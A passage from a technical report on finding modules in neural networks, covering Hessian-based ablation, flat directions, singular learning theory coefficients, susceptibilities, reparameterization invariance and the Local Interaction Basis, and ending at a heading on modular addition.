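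They describe the break as a symmetry-breaking phase transition, in which similar circuits share the pressure until one of them suddenly breaks. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let x and y be the squared distances by which two identical circuits have moved, and let the push fix their sum, x + y = R. Suppose that moving a circuit by x adds x² to the loss until x reaches 1, when the circuit is broken and further movement adds nothing more. Sharing the push equally then adds R²/2, while putting all of it on one circuit adds 1 once R is above 1. Breaking one circuit therefore adds less loss than equal sharing once R exceeds √2. If the loss were purely quadratic in distance, with equal curvatures, every way of sharing the push would add the same amount, and nothing would favor breaking one circuit over moving both. So if sphere search works for this reason, it depends on the shape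 of the loss beyond the second order.

This is only a guess at the mechanism, because Vaintrob and Rimsky did not publish the algorithm. They don't state what the second network optimizes, which eigenvectors it uses, what a unit of deformation measures or how often only one circuit breaks. For the supervised experiment, they also don't report the size of the classifier, the number of eigenvectors in V, the number of patterns or the variation between training runs.

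Vaintrob and Rimsky planned several follow-up posts, including one on the independence of circuits and one on the unsupervised algorithms. Neither seems to have appeared. A reader later asked under the original post whether an explanation of sphere search had come out, and got no reply there. Nobody appears to have published a replication of either the supervised or the unsupervised experiment. Vaintrob and Rimsky considered the unsupervised technique the part of their work least likely to carry over to large models. They called their results on the digit-and-pattern classifier promising but not definitive.

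### Is the ablation "provably robust"?

Vaintrob and Rimsky write that if one could split two modules cleanly and ablate one, the result would be "provably robust", because the network could no longer run the ablated algorithm at any level. They add that hidden parts of the ablated module are unlikely to survive, because their two modules are independent. They give no proof, and the evidence that one module is preserved is much stronger than the evidence that the other is destroyed.

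We can derive a bound for the preserved module. If the weights are at a minimum of the loss on digits and V contains the exact top k eigenvectors, any step of length s perpendicular to all of them raises the digit loss by at most ½s²λ, where λ is the next eigenvalue. This bound holds only to second order. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) gives the same two conditions for preventing forgetting with flat directions: an accurate quadratic approximation and a local minimum for each task. A network trained only on mixed images may well fail the second condition, since its weights need not be at a minimum of the loss on pure digits.

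Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, tested how well this kind of protection holds as the weights move farther. They trained small networks on five rotated versions of MNIST in turn and removed the components of each update that lay along the top Hessian eigenvectors of the earlier tasks. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the weights moved a distance of about 1.2 on average, and the projection protected the old tasks as well as two established methods did. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights moved about 8, and the network forgot roughly as much as it did without the projection.

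Close to the solution, moving a trained network along one of the top Hessian eigenvectors raised the loss more than moving it along a random direction. Beyond a certain radius, the top eigenvectors raised the loss no more than random directions did, so the Hessian at the starting point was no longer a useful guide. This radius was larger in bigger networks.

The number of protected eigenvectors matters as well. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a vision transformer on 20 tasks made from the classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy on the old tasks fell by an average of 25 percentage points. Protecting the top 10 eigenvectors of each task reduced the drop to 16 points, and protecting the top 20 reduced it to 11, though results varied a lot between runs. Protecting a few eigenvectors therefore helps, but changes in unprotected directions can still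 cause plenty of forgetting.

No similar bound applies to the damaged module. A high loss on patterns shows that the network now gives wrong answers, but it may still contain the information needed to classify the patterns correctly. Suppose the change in the weights adds 20 to the score for class 3 whenever the image is a pure pattern. The network then classifies almost every pattern as a 3, and its accuracy falls to about 10%. Subtracting 20 from that score would restore all the right answers, so none of the information has been lost.

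The projection could easily produce a change of this kind. Wu and colleagues found that the top Hessian eigenvectors of a single layer are often close to ux̄ᵀ, where x̄ is the layer's mean input and u is a direction in its output. The mean inputs for digits and patterns differ. If V covers the relevant output directions, subtracting the part of v that affects digits leaves a matrix ucᵀ, where c is perpendicular to the digits' mean input. Adding this matrix to the weights changes the layer's output by u(c·x), which is zero for the average digit image but large enough to disturb the output for a typical pattern image. This would happen even if the network used a single mechanism to classify both kinds of image.

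The results on mixed images don't rule this out. Vaintrob and Rimsky note that the mixed loss was lower than the average of the two pure losses, and they suggest that two partly redundant algorithms may be less than twice as useful as one good one. A disturbance in the first layer would produce the same result. A mixed image is half digit and half pattern, so it receives about half the disturbance that a pure pattern does. To second order, its loss rises by about a quarter as much as the pure pattern's loss, while the average of the two pure losses rises by half as much.

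Evidence from a larger model also suggests caution. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, removed knowledge from a language model with 7 billion weights using a softer version of the projection. They start from the gradient g of an objective that makes the unwanted outputs less likely, and they move the weights along

(G + λI)⁻¹g,

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix on data whose behavior they want to keep, approximated with K-FAC. This divides each component of g by the retained data's curvature in that direction plus λ, so the update is small in steep directions and large in flat ones. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) interprets the curvature in the same way, with the steep directions holding the knowledge to keep and the flat ones leaving room for unlearning. It also warns that a Hessian computed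 only once becomes less accurate as the weights move. McKinney and colleagues took eight steps and recomputed the curvature at each.

The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. But the edited model produced gibberish on some prompts about viruses or hacking, as one would expect from a disturbance triggered by the topic. Fine-tuning the model on other data also weakened the removal, which suggests that at least some of the knowledge was still in the weights. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that it was gone.

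The digit-and-pattern classifier would allow two stricter tests, which Vaintrob and Rimsky do not report. One is to show the network images whose two cues disagree, such as a digit 3 averaged with a pattern labeled 7. If the pattern module is gone and the digit module is intact, the network should output 3. If the ablation only disturbs images that look like patterns, the network's output should often match neither cue. The other test is to retrain the ablated network on half of the patterns and measure its accuracy on the other half. Because the labels are random, the first half contains no information about the second. If accuracy on the second half recovers, the memorized labels must still have been in the network after the ablation.

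## Flat directions and what they say about modules

Vaintrob and Rimsky looked for modules among the steepest directions of the loss landscape. The flat directions, which are far more numerous, also reflect a network's structure, because the number of ways to change the weights without changing the outputs depends on how many separate quantities the network computes and how it combines them.

### Features and the breadth of a basin

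The connection is easiest to see in a model whose output is a weighted sum, such as

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x².

Changing the weights by δ changes the output by δ₀ + δ₁x + δ₂x². Each change in a weight is multiplied by a function of the input, here 1, x or x², which we can call a feature. If the loss is ½(f − target)² averaged over the data and the fit is perfect, the loss rises by half the mean square of the change in the output. Each entry of the Hessian is therefore the average, over the data, of the product of two features. The diagonal entries give the size of each feature, and the off-diagonal entries give the overlap between each pair of different features.

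Suppose the data contain only x = −1 and x = 1, equally often. Then x² is always 1, which makes two of the features identical:

```
H = | 1  0  1 |
    | 0  1  0 |
    | 1  0  1 |
```

The eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. Raising θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the model has three weights but only two independent features. In general, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the number of linearly independent features. Each eigenvalue is the mean square of one combination of features, and these combinations are orthogonal. A model with fewer or smaller features sits in a broader basin.

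Flatness depends on the data as well as the model. If we add x = 0 to the data, so that all three values are equally common, the direction that was flat has a curvature of 1/6.

In a neural network, the feature for a weight is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and the same calculation holds near the trained weights. These features need not be recognizable to a person. We also can't tell which features belong to the same module by counting them.

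### Behavioral loss and the local learning coefficient

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that degenerate weights hinder interpretation because they hide the structure that matters for the outputs. They measure this degeneracy with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function.

The distance between outputs that they use in place of the training loss is called the behavioral loss,

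L_B(θ) = average over inputs x of |f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)|²,

where f_θ(x) stands for the network's outputs at weights θ. It solves two problems. As noted earlier, the trained weights are always at a minimum of it. It also distinguishes networks that have the same training loss but compute different functions. For example, a classifier that gets 90 of 100 images right might have a direction in weight space along which its ten mistakes move to other images. The training loss could be flat along this direction, but the behavioral loss would rise. For language models, they suggest using the KL divergence instead of the squared distance.

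A behavioral loss of zero means that the outputs on the data are the same, but the mechanism may differ. In the dog-breed example, if every image shows both snout and ears, only the sum of the two detectors' weights affects the output, so shifting weight from the snout detector to the ear detector is a flat direction. Discarding that direction as redundant would erase the distinction between the two modules.

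The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a solution is, and it is lower for more degenerate solutions. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near θ* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^Λ, where Λ is the coefficient. (The literature writes it as λ, but this report uses λ for eigenvalues.) If Λ = 3, halving ε divides the volume by roughly 2³ = 8.

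Suppose the loss is purely quadratic, with r positive eigenvalues λ₁, …, λᵣ and N − r exactly flat directions. The low-loss region extends √(2ε/λᵢ) along each steep direction, while its extent along the flat directions doesn't depend on ε. The volume is proportional to (√ε)ʳ = ε^(r/2), so the coefficient is r/2, which is half the Hessian's rank. The sizes of the eigenvalues affect the volume but not the exponent. The effective parameter count is twice the coefficient. For example, a network with 10 weights and 4 flat directions has r = 6, so its coefficient is 3 and its effective parameter count is 6.

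The Hessian's rank misses constraints like the one in the earlier example L = w⁴, where the low-loss region has width 2ε^¼ and the coefficient is therefore ¼. Flat directions can also interfere with each other. With L = w₁²w₂², we can move from the origin along either axis without raising the loss, but moving along both at once raises it. The weights with zero loss form a cross, and the effective parameter count is 1, even though the Hessian at the origin has rank 0.

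A real network also contains some noise left over from training, so Bushnaq and colleagues drop the limit and take the slope at a chosen loss scale ε. The result can depend heavily on that choice. Take L(w) = c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴ = 0.0001. At much larger losses the quartic term dominates, V ≈ 2ε^¼, and the slope is ¼. At much smaller losses the quadratic term dominates, V ≈ 2√ε/c, and the slope is ½. If the region reaches from −w to w, the exact slope is

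Λ(ε) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²).

| Half-width w | Loss scale ε | Coefficient Λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.251 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.333 |
| 0.03 | 0.0000098 | 0.462 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000101 | 0.495 |

Bushnaq and colleagues use the same example, but they give the threshold as c^¼ and the volume at small losses as 2√ε/c². Both appear to be slips. With c = 0.1, their threshold would be 0.56, so the coefficient at ε = 0.009 should be close to ½, but it is 0.26.

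This single weight counts as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on how much change in behavior we ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the choice of ε open, but suggest a scale close to the variation between networks if several were trained from different random starts.

### Three sources of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues, working mainly with fully connected ReLU networks, trace degeneracy to three features of a network's internal structure. For a weight that connects neuron j to neuron i in the next layer, the derivative of the output is the activation of neuron j times the gradient of the output with respect to neuron i's input. Linear dependence among the activations or among the gradients produces flat directions.

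**Dependent activations.** Suppose a layer has three neurons whose activations satisfy a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on every input. For any neuron in the next layer, adding some amount to its weights from a₁ and a₂ and subtracting the same amount from its weight from a₃ leaves its input unchanged. If the next layer has five neurons, this gives five flat directions among the 15 weights, one per neuron. The loss stays constant at any distance along these directions, not only to second order.

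In practice the dependence will only be approximate. If activations along a direction have a root-mean-square size of s, changing the weights by t along it changes the next layer's inputs by about st. The loss then rises in proportion to s²t², so a change of size 1 has little effect on the loss when s is below about √ε. Such a direction could still matter on unfamiliar inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, to push the unused weights toward zero, in which case the network would mostly ignore variation along that direction.

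**Dependent gradients.** The outputs may also be insensitive to some combination of the next layer's inputs. If they depend on two neurons' inputs p₁ and p₂ only through the sum p₁ + p₂, adding an amount to p₁ and subtracting it from p₂ has no effect. Each such combination gives one zero eigenvalue for every neuron in the previous layer. These directions may be flat only to second order. For example, if the output contains p² and p is zero on all the data, the gradient is zero, but changing p still changes the output.

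Two ReLU neurons are synchronized if they are on for exactly the same inputs. Together they act as a linear map with a shared switch, so we can mix their incoming weights and adjust their outgoing weights to keep the output the same. Suppose that on one input the neurons receive 2 and 4, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 1. Their total output is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10. Adding half of the second neuron's incoming weights to the first neuron's changes what the first receives from 2 to 4. Lowering the second neuron's outgoing weight to −0.5 restores the total, since 4 × 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 10. The same weight changes preserve the total for every input.

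If a group of s neurons is synchronized and its inputs are linearly independent, it has s² free directions. Only s of these, the rescalings of single neurons, exist without synchronization. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, gain similar free directions when two of them always attend to the same positions. For heads of dimension 64, this would add 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions.

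A network with dependent activations has fewer variables than neurons, and one with synchronized ReLUs performs fewer distinct nonlinear operations. Bushnaq and colleagues show that we can use either property to remove connections. In the example with a₃ = a₁ + a₂, the next layer can compute the same outputs from a₁ and a₂ alone, so we can set all five weights from a₃ to zero. For each effective parameter that either property eliminates, they find at least one pair of directions in adjacent layers that need not interact.

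A network with fewer connections should be easier to divide into modules. However, the freedom to move along a flat direction doesn't determine which connections to remove. Because a₁ = a₃ − a₂, we could just as well disconnect a₁, and the resulting network might divide differently.

### Are modular networks more degenerate?

Singular learning theory predicts that training favors degenerate solutions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that, all else being equal, training should then favor modular networks too.

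When nothing links two modules, their losses add, and so do their learning coefficients. A flat direction in one module then stays flat whatever happens in the other. Now suppose the first module's output depends only on the sum p + q of two of its internal variables. Raising p by t and lowering q by t then leaves the loss unchanged. If the second module starts to take p as an input through a link of weight w, the same change alters the second module's output and adds about w²t² to the loss, so the link removes a degree of freedom. The more variables the second module takes from the first, the more of the first module's flat directions are likely to disappear.

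This comparison holds the link weights fixed, but in a real network they can change as well. A single linear layer shows why this matters:

y₁ = a·x₁ + m·x₂ and y₂ = n·x₁ + b·x₂.

The layer is modular when m = n = 0. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the behavioral loss is Δa² + Δm² + Δn² + Δb², where Δ marks the change in each weight, so the effective parameter count is 4 for any values of m and n. Keeping a link at zero constrains the weights as much as keeping it at any other value, so modularity adds no degeneracy here.

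Deeper networks could differ in either direction. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not worked out the effect of varying the links, and they don't claim that modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They add that non-modular solutions may be much more common. The prediction about training comes from a theory of Bayesian learning, which they say needs to be generalized before it applies to real networks.

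They use the same reasoning to define a metric for finding modules. In the example above, the permitted change t is about √ε/w. If w is below √ε, we can change p by 1 without the link making a noticeable difference, so the link is effectively absent. A stronger link gets a score proportional to log(w/√ε). They propose dividing the network's variables into groups to minimize the total score of the links between groups.

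Logarithms make several weak links more costly than they would be if we added up the squared weights. How costly depends on ε, as these scores in base-10 logarithms show:

| Loss scale ε | Two links of weight 0.1 | One link of weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 4 | 3 |

A search would cut the two weak links at the largest of these scales and the single strong link at the smallest. The division into modules can therefore change with ε, as the parameter count did.

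The metric also gives a perfect score of zero when the whole network is one module, because there are no links to cut, so the search needs a fixed number of modules or some reward for splitting. The formula assumes that the links impose independent constraints, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it a rough approximation. The formula also doesn't follow from their definition of the effective parameter count. For a fixed link weight w, the slope of log V against log ε changes by ½ when ε falls below about w², so the link removes either one parameter or none. The logarithmic score instead measures how much the link has shrunk the low-loss volume overall. This may still be useful, but it needs its own justification.

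Finally, the metric requires a graph of interacting variables to divide. Neurons are a poor choice of variable for the reasons given earlier, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose the Interaction Basis instead.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The learning coefficient can be estimated without computing the Hessian. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, use random sampling near the trained weights:

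1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Repeatedly take a small step down the gradient, add random noise and pull the weights slightly back toward the start.
3. Average the loss over the weights visited and subtract the loss at the start.
4. Multiply by nβ, the number that sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss.

In the ideal case, the sampling visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL). A quadratic direction then raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), regardless of its steepness. A direction where the loss rises like w⁴ raises it by 1/(4nβ), and a flat direction adds nothing. After step 4, these directions contribute ½, ¼ and 0 to the coefficient, which matches its definition.

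Wang and colleagues refine the coefficient by varying only the weights of one attention head, which gives a coefficient for that head, or by measuring the loss on a different kind of text. They applied this to a small attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads. Two of the heads are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, they help predict B after the next A. Two previous-token heads and a current-token head support the induction heads. Wang and colleagues call the rest multigram heads, which mostly store common sequences of tokens.

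They tracked each head's coefficient through training and clustered the resulting curves by shape. The clusters matched the head types they had identified independently, using attention patterns and ablations. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients had memorized more sequences, while heads with lower ones followed simple rules such as induction or bracket matching.

The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablating that head did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it had specialized in code.

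The coefficients also led Wang and colleagues to a group of heads they had not known about. Partway through training, the first layer's multigram heads seemed to lose information about simple sequences. Further tests suggested that these heads had started passing information to the second layer's multigram heads. For example, one second-layer head came to rely on the first-layer heads to close nested brackets, but not simple ones.

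These groupings are useful, but the method treats each attention head as a unit, so it can't find a module that occupies part of a head or a direction across several heads. Wang and colleagues also needed the whole training history and could not confidently cluster the heads from their final coefficients alone. They trust the order of the estimates more than their values, since no one knows the true coefficients of a transformer.

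They compared the results with two simpler measures based on the Hessian, its trace and its rank. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, separated some of the same groups, but its curves were noisier and one induction head resembled the multigram heads. The rank should be more closely related to the coefficient, because half the rank is a lower bound on it. But they had to choose an arbitrary cutoff for counting an eigenvalue as zero, and they considered the rank results inconclusive.

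### Susceptibilities

A single coefficient per head measures how much the head's weights matter, but not for which predictions. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, address this with susceptibilities, which measure how a part of the model responds when a certain kind of text becomes slightly more common in the data. For a head C and a token y that follows a text x, the susceptibility is

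χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Here φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only C's weights move, ℓ_xy is the loss on this one prediction, L is the overall loss, and the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps predict y. A positive value suggests the head hinders that prediction.

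They computed susceptibilities for the same kind of two-layer transformer, with 3 million weights, and arranged them in a table with a row for each prediction and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis on each layer separately to find the main patterns of variation. The first pattern was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It mostly separated the starts of words from their ends.

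The second pattern had one sign on all five heads of the induction circuit and the opposite sign on all the others, and this held in four separately trained models. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so the match in each layer is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the pattern explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so someone who didn't already know about the induction circuit would have had little reason to single out this pattern. A third pattern seemed to involve bracket matching, though less clearly.

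The susceptibilities correlated very little with how ablating the heads changed individual predictions. Baker and colleagues take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. The low correlation also means that we can't confirm a susceptibility by ablating the head and looking at the same prediction.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 predictions, linked each prediction to the ones with the most similar susceptibilities, and searched this network for well-separated groups. They found 510 clusters, including clusters of words that start a sentence, brackets after function names, and the exponent 2 in formulas. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations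 into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

These clusters are groups of predictions, not weights. Gordon and colleagues argue that predictions cluster when the next token follows for similar reasons and the model has developed a response to that pattern. A cluster is therefore a promising place to look for a module, but we can't tell from it which weights to change or whether the rest of the model would keep working afterward.

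### How much does sampling add to curvature?

Researchers have since applied these sampling methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a model with 9 billion weights that scores other models' answers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests what the estimates mean in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The tests used strings of nested brackets, and the researchers first used ablation and similar interventions to identify the parts of the model that help to close the brackets.

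Standard sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the region around the trained model. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions made the samples almost independent of the loss, leaving them with no useful information about it.

Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random weight changes and kept only those that preserved the predictions. With changes of about 2.5% of a weight's typical size, the average rise in the loss differed from the Fisher matrix's prediction by only 0.04%. For a purely quadratic loss, the estimated coefficient is

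½ Σᵢ τr²λᵢ / (1 + τr²λᵢ),

where r is the size of the changes, τ sets how strongly low loss is favored and λᵢ are the Fisher eigenvalues. Each steep direction adds about ½ and each flat one about 0. The spectrum has no gap between steep and flat, so the total keeps growing with τ. Over the upper part of the range they studied, a hundredfold increase in τ would raise it about 16-fold. As in the one-weight example, there is no single effective parameter count to find.

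This greatly weakens the argument that sampling can detect what curvature misses, at least in this model. As long as the samples stay where the predictions are preserved, they measure almost the same thing as the Fisher matrix. The implications are less clear for the smaller transformers, where the sampled coefficients separated the head types better than the Hessian trace did.

At the end of training, the estimated coefficients ranked the 144 attention heads and other layers of Pythia-1B roughly as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text, so they could not tell whether the model uses different parts there.

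They found that removing all eight attention heads in the first layer does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, so the heads are highly redundant. Yet the group's coefficient was only 5.8% below the sum of its members' coefficients. If the coefficients of separate modules add up, one might expect a much larger gap for redundant heads. A search that relied on coefficients adding up would treat these heads as nearly separate modules, even though they can stand in for one another.

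## Finding a basis that does not depend on neurons

The sampling estimates for attention heads use the model's existing division into heads, which Hessian eigenvectors don't need. The eigenvectors are basis-agnostic in the sense that, as noted earlier, rotating the axes of weight space doesn't change their directions. Rescaling an axis can change them, because they depend on the Euclidean distance between weight settings. The top eigenvector is the direction in which a step of length 1 raises the loss most, where the squared length of a step is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. This treats a change of 0.1 in one weight as equal in size to a change of 0.1 in any other, which nothing in the network's function justifies.

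### One function, two sets of eigenvectors

The smallest two-layer network, f(x) = a·b·x, multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If the correct answer is x and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits perfectly, and at any such pair the Hessian is

```
H = | b²  1  |
    | 1   a² |
```

Its non-zero eigenvalue is a² + b². Here are two of the perfect fits:

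| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | x | x |
| Non-zero eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Its eigenvector | (1, 1) | (0.01, 1) |
| Flat direction | (1, −1) | (100, −1) |
| Rank | 1 | 1 |

The steepest direction is an equal mix of both weights in the first network and almost entirely b in the second. Treating the top eigenvector as a module would therefore place the computation in both layers of one network and only in the second layer of the other, although the two networks do the same thing. Changing both weights by the same percentage is a step along (1, 1) in the first network and along (100, 1) in the second, where it is nearly perpendicular to the top eigenvector. The flat directions do correspond, since in both networks a grows by some small percentage and b shrinks by the same percentage.

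ReLU networks allow such rescaling for whole layers as well as for single neurons. It doesn't affect the function, but it changes all the common measures of the Hessian, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), if a network's output doesn't depend on the length of a weight vector, every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp or flat. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that the gradient isn't invariant to rescaling either, so a method that uses gradients in place of the Hessian has the same problem.

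### What survives a change of scale

Suppose we describe a step δ in new coordinates δ′, with δ = Rδ′ for some invertible matrix R. The rise in the loss is the same in both descriptions, so the new Hessian has to be RᵀHR. Unless R is a rotation, this can change both the eigenvalues and the directions of the eigenvectors, but several things survive:

- the rise in the loss for any particular step
- the flat directions, and therefore the rank
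- the number of positive and the number of negative eigenvalues
- the local learning coefficient, because the change multiplies every low-loss volume by the same factor and leaves the exponent alone.

A nonlinear change of coordinates preserves the first three to second order, but only where the gradient is zero. For example, the loss L = w has no curvature, but substituting w = u² gives L = u², which has a curvature of 2. This is another reason to use the behavioral loss, whose gradient is always zero at the trained weights.

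We can count the steep directions from the surviving quantities, but to divide those directions into modules, we need a different way to measure the size of a step.

We could measure changes relative to the size of the weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) points out that scaling everything by the length of the whole weight vector doesn't work. In the example above, the eigenvalue times the squared length is 4 for the first network and about 10,002 for the second. If we instead multiply the curvature along each weight by that weight's square, we get a²b² = 1 for both weights in both networks. But this makes single weights the units again, which we wanted to avoid. Using one length per layer avoids this, but corrects only for the rescaling of whole layers.

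*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) gives a general solution, which is to choose a metric and convert it along with the Hessian H whenever the coordinates change. The metric is a matrix P that defines the squared length of a step δ as δᵀPδ. The eigenvalues of P⁻¹H are then invariant, as are their sum and product. If P measures relative changes in a and b, the non-zero eigenvalue is 2 for both networks in the table. However, any correctly converted metric gives invariant eigenvalues, so we can't use invariance to choose between metrics.

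With data for two tasks, one task's curvature can serve as the yardstick for the other's. We look for directions v with

H_A v = μ(H_A + H_B)v,

where μ is a generalized eigenvalue. It equals task A's share of the total curvature along v. In new coordinates, both sides gain the same factor Rᵀ, so μ stays the same and v still represents the same direction.

In the earlier example with two weights, the solutions are (1, 1) with μ = 1, which affects only task A, and (1, −1) with μ = 0, which affects only task B. Recording φ = 2θ₂ in place of θ₂ changed task A's top eigenvector to (4, 1), but it does not change these two directions. They also remain distinct when both tasks have a curvature of 4 and the summed Hessian therefore has no preferred direction. For the two tasks whose steep directions are 60° apart, the solutions are the two directions found earlier that each harm only one task. In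 a larger network, both tasks would depend about equally on any direction with μ near ½.

In a large network, most directions are nearly flat for both tasks, so the calculation needs a damping term λI like the one in *CBD*. But this term measures ordinary squared distance, so the result again depends on the scale of the weights. We also need to know the two tasks in advance.

### The Interaction Basis

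Bushnaq and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need separate tasks. It finds a new set of axes for the activations in each layer, called the Interaction Basis. Let f be the list of activations in a layer. The method uses two matrices:

G = average over inputs of f fᵀ,

M = average over inputs of Σₖ gₖgₖᵀ,

where gₖ is the gradient of the network's k-th output with respect to f. G measures how much the activations vary in each direction, and M measures how strongly the outputs respond.

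They derive these matrices from the Hessian of the behavioral loss. Each entry averages a product of two activations and two gradients. They assume that the activations are independent of the gradients and that different layers don't interact. The Hessian then splits into one block per layer, each a product of an activation matrix and a gradient matrix, as in K-FAC. Carrying the gradients back through the layer's weights gives M.

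The assumption about layers looks doubtful for language models, given the strong links between layers that Granziol and Juarev measured in Qwen-0.6B.

The Interaction Basis makes G and M diagonal at the same time. First we rotate and rescale the activations so that every direction has a mean square of 1, which is called whitening. Then we rotate to the eigenvectors of M. This doesn't undo the whitening, because the mean square stays at 1 in every direction after any rotation. Directions with no variation or no effect on the output drop out, which removes dependent activations and dependent gradients, the first two of the three sources of degeneracy.

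Whitening amounts to choosing a metric in which a change in the activations is measured relative to how much they vary on the data. If we replace f with Qf for any invertible matrix Q and adjust the next weights to compensate, the product GM becomes Q(GM)Q⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. In the a·b network, the hidden activation is ax, so G = a² and M = b². Their product is 1 × 1 = 1 at (1, 1) and 100 × 0.01 = 1 at (10, 0.1). Bushnaq and colleagues prove that the basis also stays the same under any such change, apart from the signs of the axes, if no two eigenvalues of the whitened M are equal.

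### The Local Interaction Basis, step by step

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a practical method. It uses gradients of the next layer's features instead of gradients of the final outputs, which takes less compute and is meant to simplify the connections between neighboring layers.

1. Choose the layers to analyze and record their activations on a dataset. In a transformer, each layer's list also includes any information that earlier layers are passing forward unchanged.
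2. In each layer, subtract the mean and find the principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance. Drop directions with practically no variance and scale the others to a variance of 1. In the last layer, keep the principal components without rescaling them.
3. Starting from the second-to-last layer and working backward, compute the derivative of every feature in the next layer with respect to every whitened direction in this one. Do this for every input, and stack the results into one tall matrix.
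4. Find the right singular vectors of this matrix, which are the eigenvectors of the local version of M. Drop those with no effect on the next layer, and scale each of the others by its singular value. The result is the layer's features.
5. Score the interaction between each pair of features in adjacent layers.
6. Remove the weakest interactions for as long as the network still performs well.
7. Cluster the remaining graph into modules.

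A layer with two neurons shows what steps 2 to 4 achieve. Suppose that p and q are uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, and that the neurons hold p + q and p − q. The next layer computes 3p and q, so each of its outputs depends on both neurons and there are four interactions. Both neurons have a variance of 2 and they are uncorrelated, so principal component analysis (PCA) finds no preferred direction. After whitening, the gradient matrix is

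```
M = | 5  4 |
    | 4  5 |
```

with eigenvalue 9 along (1, 1)/√2 and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1)/√2. The scaled features are 3p and q, and each interacts with only one output. If the next layer computed p and q with equal strength, both eigenvalues would be 1, and the method couldn't recover p and q from the mixture.

Bushnaq and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, each feature interacts with exactly one feature in the next layer. With nonlinear layers, the gradients vary from input to input. They haven't proven that one basis for the whole dataset gives the fewest interactions.

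Step 5 uses integrated gradients. It scores the influence of feature j on feature i by scaling all the layer's activations by a factor α, averaging the derivative of feature i with respect to feature j as α goes from 0 to 1, and multiplying by the value of feature j. For a function z² at z = 3, the average derivative is 3 and the score is 9, which is the full change in the function from z = 0. Multiplying the derivative at z = 3 by 3 would give 18. The score for the whole dataset is the root mean square over all inputs, so positive and negative influences don't cancel.

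To ablate a single interaction, they run the layer twice, once normally and once with feature j set to zero. They take feature i from the second run and every other feature from the first. To measure sparsity, they remove interactions in order of increasing score and count how many must remain to keep the network's performance above a set level.

Each remaining interaction is weighted for clustering by log(E/E₀), where E is its score and E₀ is the smallest score among the interactions that had to be kept, following the logarithmic modularity metric described earlier. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in graphs, then searches for groups whose internal links are stronger than chance would predict. Comparing against chance stops the algorithm from simply putting every feature in one group. In theory, modules should be groups that we could disconnect by removing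 only a few features, but finding them takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm counts links instead.

### Modular addition

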